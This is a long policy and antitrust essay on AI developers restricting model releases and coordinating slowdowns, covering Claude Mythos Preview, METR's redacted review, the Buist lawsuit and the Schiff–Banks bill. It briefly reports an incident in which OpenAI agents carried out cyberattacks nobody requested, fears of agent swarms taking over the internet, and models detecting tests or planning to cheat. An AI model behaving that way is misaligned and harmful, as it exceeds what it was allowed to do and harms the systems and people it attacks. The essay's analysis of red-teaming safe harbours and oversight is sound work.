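OpenAI drew wide attention to restricted release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it at first published only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time two graduate students had built their own copy. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, cites GPT-2 as a case of crying wolf, because the large-scale harms never came. OpenAI's fear now looks exaggerated, but the restriction lasted only nine months, which limited the harm from the mistake.

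*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the same strategy in Anthropic's announcement, on 7 April 2026, that it had a model too good at hacking for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw.

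Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

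### Why defenders might go first

A newly discovered software flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. If a developer releases a hacking model to everyone at once, attackers and defenders start on the same day, but an attacker needs only one flaw that still works. A head start helps defenders more when fixing is slow. Anthropic reported in June that defenders now spent most of their time confirming flaws, reporting them to whoever maintained the software, and fixing them, rather than finding them.

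The head start is also temporary. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If it was right, even a permanent restriction would not protect anyone for long, so a short one could provide most of the benefit.

All of this depends on the model being as capable as Anthropic said. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were overhyped and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model themselves. But at least one government body, the AI Security Institute, could evaluate it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

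For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find in June. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had called the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

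Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI found the evidence on how well models discover them much less clear. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model's main advantage in discovery may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

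This split supports Anthropic's case. Attackers gain most from a model that writes exploits, and that is where Mythos Preview clearly improved on earlier models. Defenders who were left out could still search for flaws with models already on sale, so they lost less than the headlines implied. They did miss out on the free usage, but safety did not require Anthropic to reserve that for organisations with access to Mythos Preview. It could have offered the others credits for its older models on the same day.

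### What the selected firms gain

Early access can help the public and still hurt a competitor. Suppose one browser has 950 million users and another has 50 million. Attackers succeed three times a month against each browser, and each success harms one in 10,000 of that browser's users, for a total of 300,000 victims a month. The larger browser's developer then gets early access and fixes its flaws, so the attackers turn to the smaller browser and succeed six times a month. The total falls to 30,000 victims a month, but the smaller browser's victims double from 15,000 to 30,000, which gives its users a good reason to switch.

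Anthropic gave access to organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it also favours the largest firm in every market. Once Anthropic has admitted one browser maker, admitting its qualified competitors too is usually the safest and fairest course.

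Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Being selected also has value apart from the model. Elisity, a network security software vendor, advertises itself as the first of its type to announce that Anthropic had verified it.

Singh goes further and argues that Project Glasswing may break section 1 of the Sherman Act. The partners agreed to share information and best practices, which could align their behaviour in the market. Google can secure its products before smaller competitors can, and the coalition includes CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Singh also notes that Anthropic left out OpenAI, Meta and Oracle, and finds it unclear how Anthropic decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

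Her concern about information sharing seems stronger than her suggestion that the project could be an illegal boycott. Anthropic has wide freedom to choose its customers. A boycott would need an agreement about whom to exclude, so an investigator should ask whether any partner had a say in a competitor's application. Google builds frontier models too, which doesn't fit a simple plan to exclude AI rivals, although Google was an investor in Anthropic.

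The US Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), after a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers expelled a member. It held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. A model about seven months ahead of the trend might count as essential in a fast-moving security market, but that argument weakens as comparable models are released.

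Singh suggests a modest remedy: the partners could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter could confine the sharing to security risks, limit how long access stays exclusive, and bar partners from using the model to improve their ordinary products.

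### Criteria, duration and appeals

A security measure has criteria and a duration that depend on the danger, and some way to correct mistakes. Favouritism usually lacks at least one of these. Anthropic's arrangements improved a good deal on these points between April and October, when it replaced case-by-case selection with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules.

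| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get access | Launch partners and over 40 chosen organisations | Organisations, and individuals at the lowest level |
| Criteria | Work on critical software | Listed security controls and evidence of security work |
| Time to a decision | None stated | Two days at the lowest level, two weeks at the middle one, no target at the highest |
| After a refusal | No procedure stated | New application after seven days |

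An outsider can verify most of the October criteria. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify for the middle level with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can instead show a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. These options matter for competition because a rule that accepted only well-known certificates would shut out new firms.

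An earlier version of the programme could already approve applications quickly. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked the author's work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon.

The provision for appeals is weaker, because a rejected applicant can reapply with better evidence but the same company makes the decision. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaches its policies. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* suggests that the lack of a hearing would not by itself violate antitrust law. Still, an appeal to someone outside the company would make errors easier to find and give Anthropic a defence against the charge that it punishes competitors.

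That charge is plausible because Anthropic competes with some of the applicants. It sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. A security company that wants to put the less restricted models into its own product must get into the programme and then tell Anthropic what the product does and who uses it. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model directly. In June, Claude Security ran on public models, so Anthropic was not then giving itself an advantage it denied to others. Anyone judging the programme should check whether that is still true.

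Acceptance rates would be another useful check. If Anthropic approved 80% of hospitals but only 30% of companies that sell code scanners, even though both groups had submitted similar evidence, it would need to explain the difference.

The US government now reviews applications for the highest level of access jointly with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also reports that, after export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign power grid may be just as vulnerable as an American one, so a decision based on nationality needs a reason other than protecting critical software.

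### How developers can block outside research

To test whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it for that help. Terms of use generally forbid such requests, and automated systems can't easily distinguish a test from a real attempt. The developer can then suspend the account, which ends the study and may block the researcher's access for other work. In 2023 and 2024 the artist Reid Southen lost several accounts with Midjourney, an image generator, while he was showing that it would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney had a legitimate interest in limiting misuse, but also an interest in stopping embarrassing evidence about copyright.

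Developers also hide model reasoning that researchers want to see. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. It also warned some users who tried to extract the full text. That text can reveal that a model has detected a test or plans to cheat, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

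Hiding the reasoning protects against distillation. But a safety researcher might need 1,000 examples, while the copying Anthropic alleged involved millions of exchanges. A developer could show identified researchers the full reasoning for up to a fixed number of answers, which would be of little use for distillation. OpenAI can share full reasoning traces without publishing them, as it did with METR when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025.

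### The safe-harbour proposal

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a more general solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the developer's rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend those people's accounts for that research.

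The technical promise is harder to keep, since any criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. They did not consider the companies' own researcher programmes an adequate substitute. A developer that picks its evaluators can pick friendly ones, and the evaluators know that they may lose access if they report harsh findings.

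Companies have since adopted parts of this. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited outsiders to find ways around its model safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further by committing companies that sign its safety chapter not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models under certain conditions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. The Cyber Verification Program now admits individual researchers too, but it relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not help researchers studying biological misuse.

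These steps mostly protect people a developer has invited or approved. The original proposal would protect anyone who followed the rules, including people the developer would never have chosen. That is its main advantage as a check on developers using safety as a pretext, and probably why companies have been slow to adopt it in full.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR got much better access than most researchers, but readers still can't check most of its work. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of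 the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Redaction on this scale was new in METR's published work with the company. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, it judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

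Anthropic's reason is believable, because data on which methods speed up AI research would help any competitor, including one with weaker safeguards. But the data would help a careful competitor just as much, and a company would want to keep it secret even if AI posed no danger. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, White (2026) gave both reasons, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" and saying that it could accelerate other developers. Critics would have difficulty challenging this secrecy under antitrust law, because a firm normally has no duty to share its trade secrets with competitors.

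Anthropic cites the growing speed of AI research to explain why it limits what Fable 5 will do for other developers and why the whole industry should slow down. The evidence for that speed is now largely secret, for fear that publishing it would speed up research further. A competitor or legislator who doubts the danger therefore has to accept METR's judgement.

That judgement matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Experts outside METR and Anthropic might interpret the data differently, but they can't see it. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

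Redaction can also change what the public believes. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought a higher figure was plausible. People who read only the public report could not tell how close the estimate was to two. METR drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

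### What confidential review can and can't replace

The August case is good evidence that confidential review can catch a misleading claim while protecting a developer's secrets. METR saw the private figures, found that the public wording understated them, and said so without revealing the company's methods.

It can't give outsiders a way to check the reviewer. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but refused to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair replied the same day, 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that keeping material out of print was no reason to withhold it from Parliament, and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is a good test of Anthropic's safety justification. If the danger is that other developers will learn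 the methods, sharing the report confidentially with the committee adds little to that danger unless the copy leaks.

Confidential review also depends on the company's continued consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A developer that can choose its reviewers for each model may avoid the one most likely to object, even if the reviewers it chooses are all honest.

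Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the deeper objection that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but AI developers don't make standard claims about this risk that a reviewer could simply confirm or refute. She writes in the subtitle that safety standards can't develop "if we have to rely on opaque judgment". Scientists improve their methods partly by finding faults in each other's evidence, which they can't do if only one small group has seen it.

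A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could study the same material and report where it disagreed with METR. Anthropic could also publish the evidence after a delay, since research methods in this field age quickly. It took a similar approach to many unfixed software flaws when it announced Mythos Preview, publishing a cryptographic hash of the details and promising to reveal them after a fix. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. A hash of the redacted evidence would reveal nothing now, but would let readers confirm later that Anthropic had released the same material METR saw.

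## Judging agreements between developers to slow down or share information

Anthropic can hold back its own models and evidence, but it can't make its competitors slow down. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that if one developer stops, another takes the lead and the danger remains. Each developer may also believe that it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should keep going, even if all would prefer a general slowdown. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

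The natural solution is for developers to agree to slow down together, but section 1 of the Sherman Act is aimed at agreements between competitors. An agreement to develop or release less restricts output, which can raise prices as effectively as price-fixing because buyers compete for whatever is still on sale. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, in which the US Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se.

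The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some limits, but it struck down the limits on television anyway. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since each of them can sell models without any agreement. Even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would bar them from arguing that competition itself is too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the people at risk are mostly outside the market. But he doesn't expect a developer's lawyers to risk the company on that possibility.

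### Why a pause resembles a cartel

Suppose two developers, A and B, decide each month whether to race or pause. The invented payoffs below combine each developer's profit with the value it places on safety.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| A races | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. They therefore both race and get 4 each, although both would rather have 6.

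If "pause" meant "charge a high price", the same table could describe a price-fixing cartel, whose members also do best as a group when they all cooperate, though each gains by cheating. The table leaves out the effects on everyone else. A cartel's customers pay more and get nothing for it. When AI developers pause, their customers wait longer for better models, but those customers and many other people may be safer. So a judge can't tell from the developers' incentives which kind of agreement this is.

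Pauses and cartels both need some defence against cheating. Suppose A and B agree to pause for 12 months, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other racing. A developer earns 6 a month while both pause, 9 while it races alone, and 4 once both race. If both keep the agreement, each earns 12 × 6 = 72. A developer that races from the first month and is caught after *k* months earns 9*k* + 4(12 − *k*), or 48 + 5*k*. Cheating therefore yields 68 if detection takes four months, which is less than 72, but 73 if detection takes five.

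Cheating near the end is harder to deter. A developer that secretly races for the last *k* months gains 3 in each of them, and the pause is over before the other can respond. To deter this, the agreement needs a penalty greater than 3*k* that still applies after the pause ends. If detection takes two months, the penalty must exceed 6, and if it takes five, the penalty must exceed 15. Quick verification allows a smaller penalty, while a pause with no verification and no penalty will probably fail.

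The same features make the pause easier to attack in court. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection would establish the agreement's existence and terms. Lawyers trying to prove a cartel usually have to piece these together from phone records and suspicious price movements, but a pause with an inspection schedule and a list of fines would give them that evidence directly. Developers could make their agreement harder to prove by keeping it vague, but it would then be less likely to hold.

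### Earlier agreements to slow a technology

Authorities have treated agreements to delay a technology as restraints on competition even when nobody fixed a price. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to hold back exhaust pollution controls. The companies settled the same year.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler. The three carmakers had coordinated the size of their tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The case was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development.

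Unlike the carmakers, who delayed a remedy, AI developers who agreed to pause would be delaying the hazard itself. That large moral difference is a good reason for an authority not to act against a genuine pause, but it doesn't clearly put the pause in a different legal category. More encouragingly, the Commission told the carmakers that some of their other cooperation raised no concern, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank. A common format for safety tests would be a rough equivalent in AI.

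### Forms of cooperation by legal risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme for a pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Researchers would investigate and reduce the danger, and work would resume once the models met defined safety thresholds. Felstead assesses several versions of the scheme by how firmly the developers commit. The table adds two milder forms of cooperation.

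| Form | What the developers promise each other | Risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat reports | To pass on warnings | Low, if the reports leave out prices and product plans |
| Joint testing | To examine each other's models | Low for models on sale, higher for unreleased ones |
| Each pauses by its own choice | Nothing | Low |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Formally nothing, but one firm's failed test stops the others | Substantial |
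| Binding pause | To stop work under stated conditions | Highest, possibly illegal per se |

Developers already share threat reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing information about capabilities requires the most care, because a developer that warns that its next model can design a pathogen also tells its competitors roughly how capable a model they will soon compete with. A report can usually describe the danger and the test that revealed it without giving a release date.

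Joint testing can find faults that a developer's own staff miss. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models. The companies used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. If so, the law made the exercise less useful, because faults are easier to fix before release.

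In the auditor version, each developer has a separate contract, which is meant to avoid an agreement between competitors. The retailer Toys "R" Us used a similar structure when it made separate arrangements with toy manufacturers to restrict sales to discount clubs. The manufacturers agreed on the understanding that their competitors would too, and in 2000 a US federal appeals court upheld a finding that this was a boycott among them. An AI auditor's contracts would have a similar problem if one developer's failed test stopped another developer's work.

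The contracts would be legally safer if each covered only the signer's own models and applied regardless of what other developers did. They would then resemble ordinary product certification, but they would lose much of their benefit, since a competitor with a similar but untested model could carry on.

Even a promise that looks one-sided can become an agreement. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that a promise only to stop competing might count as unilateral, but the rival would have to accept OpenAI's help. The two companies would then have agreed that one of them should stop competing.

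### The events of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including on the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet.

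Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed itself to doing. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. He wrote that the US government need not take part in the talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

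He also argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is a reasonable argument to make to a company that fears falling behind. It would also help an antitrust lawyer challenge the coordination, because it describes competitors slowing down together so that none of them loses ground.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates that remark to two days after the essay. The following day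 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### What the plaintiffs in *Buist* must prove

On 18 September, four consumers sued all four companies in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege a horizontal agreement among the companies to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They seek an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove.

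The plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". An agreement made in public can still be illegal, but praising an essay doesn't amount to accepting an offer, and Amodei didn't name a rate of progress that the others could adopt. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just that competitors acted alike.

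Lehane's remark is probably the most useful of the plaintiffs' facts, because it concerns contact between competitors. Its importance depends on what they were working on during those several weeks. Comparing safety tests would be ordinary cooperation, but discussing when to train the next model would be close to what the complaint alleges.

The plaintiffs also treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent. The inference from the request is weak. A careful company asks whether a plan is lawful before acting on it, and companies would stop asking if courts held the question against them. Amodei's request also suggests that he thought the important conversations were still to come. Altman's remark is more awkward for the companies, but he was talking about making the public confident in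 safety, which doesn't necessarily require anyone to slow down.

If the court finds an agreement to limit output and applies the per se rule, the plaintiffs won't have to define a market or answer the safety justification. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the companies' fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

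To recover damages, private plaintiffs must show that they lost something, even under the per se rule. The plaintiffs here say slower progress makes a subscription worth less. But they sued six days after the essay was published, and developers take months to train a frontier model, so nothing said on 12 September had probably made a subscriber's product worse by then. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so the request for one looks stronger than the claim for damages.

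Damages would be hard to calculate but potentially large. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and an illegal slowdown makes the service worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber loses $6 and the class loses $60 million, which becomes $180 million after trebling. US law also allows plaintiffs to collect the whole sum from a single defendant, which can't then make the others pay their share. The 5% would be hard to estimate because an expert would have to work out how good the models would have been without the agreement.

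The companies had not commented when the suit was first reported, and no ruling has been reported since. In cases like this, the first important decision usually comes on a motion to dismiss, when the judge considers whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a violation.

### Anthropic's self-imposed delays

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). Smaller research projects would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He described the two delays as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wanted, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

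These steps carry little antitrust risk. Section 1 doesn't apply to decisions a company makes alone, and a firm that delays its own product gives competitors a chance to gain customers rather than monopolising the market. A subscriber who dislikes the delay can switch to another developer.

Such steps may achieve little by themselves, since other developers can keep going while Anthropic waits. Amodei hopes they will follow Anthropic's example, which he calls the race to the top. He says other companies adopt a good practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it.

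If the example works, it may create its own legal problem. In an earlier essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A promise that depends on what competitors do can look like an invitation to coordinate. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, charged the truck-rental company U-Haul with inviting a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. U-Haul settled, and the FTC didn't need to show that the competitor had accepted.

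An unconditional delay for a stated safety reason carries much less legal risk than a conditional one. If OpenAI announced its own six-week delay in January, the similarity alone wouldn't prove an agreement, though the *Buist* plaintiffs would certainly cite it. OpenAI's best protection would be a record showing that it had decided on its own evidence and would have waited even if Anthropic had not.

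### The Schiff–Banks bill

Developers that want to act together could ask Congress to change the law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. A summary from Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a response to Chinese distillation of American models and lists Google among its supporters. The summary's list of what companies could do includes only sharing information and assistance, but the bill would also let them agree to delay or limit AI development.

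**Covered risks.** The bill lists six risks: theft, distillation or use of AI by a hostile state in a way that seriously threatens national security; substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system; AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these; and vulnerability to unauthorised access. Economic disruption isn't on the list, although Amodei gives it as one of AI's main risks. The race between companies isn't on it either, so developers would have to connect a general slowdown to one of the listed dangers.

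Under the bill, companies that plan a joint delay must first tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division which risk they fear and how far the restriction would go. They don't need approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill doesn't limit how long the restriction may last. The department may use the notice only to seek an injunction and must keep it from the public, so a start-up that lost access to a model might never learn that the companies had filed a notice.

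The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that claims it must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. Only an insubstantial part of the action may have served another purpose. This standard is demanding in an industry where mixed motives are probably normal. A company must also sign the agreement without knowing whether its partners' emails reveal other motives. The bill requires each company's purpose to be assessed separately, so one partner's commercial motive might not defeat the others' defence, but they could still face a long trial.

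The summary says price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation would remain illegal, but the clause to that effect refers only to the part of the bill on sharing information and assistance, not the part on joint delays and limits. The purpose test would still catch most disguised price-fixing, because few companies could prove that they fixed prices solely for safety. But the exemption might well protect a boycott. Suppose three developers agree to refuse customers who train rival models, because they fear that those models will escape human control. Their agreement would limit the use of AI for a reason listed in the bill.

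The US attorney general can still ask a court for an injunction against an agreement if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the agreement is reasonably likely to raise AI security risks overall. The second ground is useful against a pause that would mainly help a less careful developer catch up, but it doesn't cover one that slightly reduces danger while greatly harming customers.

The bill does fairly well on two of the five questions for a safety justification, the kind of danger and the real reason. It has no test for whether a less restrictive alternative would have been enough, or whether the benefit was worth the harm to competition. Lawmakers could fix much of this by adding a set end date, a short public version of each notice, and a requirement to explain why milder measures would not work. They could also add joint delays to the list of illegal conduct, though they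 would have to decide whether a safety agreement may ever exclude a customer.

### Other legal routes

Developers can get antitrust protection from sources other than Congress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that several existing routes leave them more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The main options differ considerably in what they protect.

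| Route | What developers gain | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions about one plan | Suits by private parties and states, or a change of policy |
| New federal guidelines | A general account of what the agencies will tolerate | The same suits, since courts needn't follow guidelines |
| Existing law on joint research | The rule of reason, and single instead of treble damages | Any agreement that restricts output |
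| Schiff–Banks bill | A defence covering information sharing and joint delays | Proof of purpose, possibly after years in court |
| Statutory duty to stop | No need for an agreement | Whether Congress passes it and sets the right threshold |

A business review letter suits a specific and limited plan. In 2014 the Justice Department issued one for a platform on which companies could share reports of cyberattacks, and the same year it and the FTC said antitrust law shouldn't block properly designed sharing. Developers could describe an exchange of AI threat reports in much the same terms. A letter on a binding pause would be much harder to get. Even a favourable letter wouldn't have stopped the *Buist* plaintiffs, who can sue without the department's permission.

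General guidelines would help companies that can't wait for a letter each time. The agencies had such guidelines from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew them as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead reports that the agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and that several submissions asked them to protect joint work on AI safety.

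The old guidelines would not have protected the leading developers much. One safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and another covered research projects if there were at least three comparable efforts outside them. Two of five frontier developers could have tested models together under the second rule, but four could not. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se. Felstead thinks it would help if the agencies explained in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

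The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Those conditions are stricter than the Schiff–Banks bill's in the ways that matter most to an excluded competitor.

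A statute could also require developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold. Companies that obey such a law aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The government would handle verification and penalties, so these would no longer be evidence of a cartel. Felstead called this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. President Donald Trump rejected the industry's calls for regulation in September and said efforts to limit AI were part of a "conspiracy".

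### Whether developers need an exemption

Hanley and Rao call the exemption a ruse and offer a way to structure safety talks without it, at least until Washington provides better leadership. There are good reasons for their scepticism. The size of the request seems to depend on who describes it. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The headline indicates that the Trump administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out.

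An exemption would also come at a convenient time for the leading developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. If every developer stops at once, the leader stays ahead. But a pause that applied only to the strongest models would let the others catch up, so a leader that supported it would be giving up some of its lead.

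Antitrust exemptions can also outlast the reasons for them. Congress gave insurers a broad exemption in 1945 and took 76 years to repeal most of it for health insurance. AI changes so quickly that an exemption written for today's four leading developers could soon protect a different group, whose safety record nobody has examined.

Supporters of an exemption worry more about what a company's lawyers will advise than about what a court would finally decide. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Felstead lists what a developer's general counsel must consider: years of litigation, treble damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials approve. A company can avoid these risks by not cooperating with other developers,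 but the harm from that choice falls mostly on other people.

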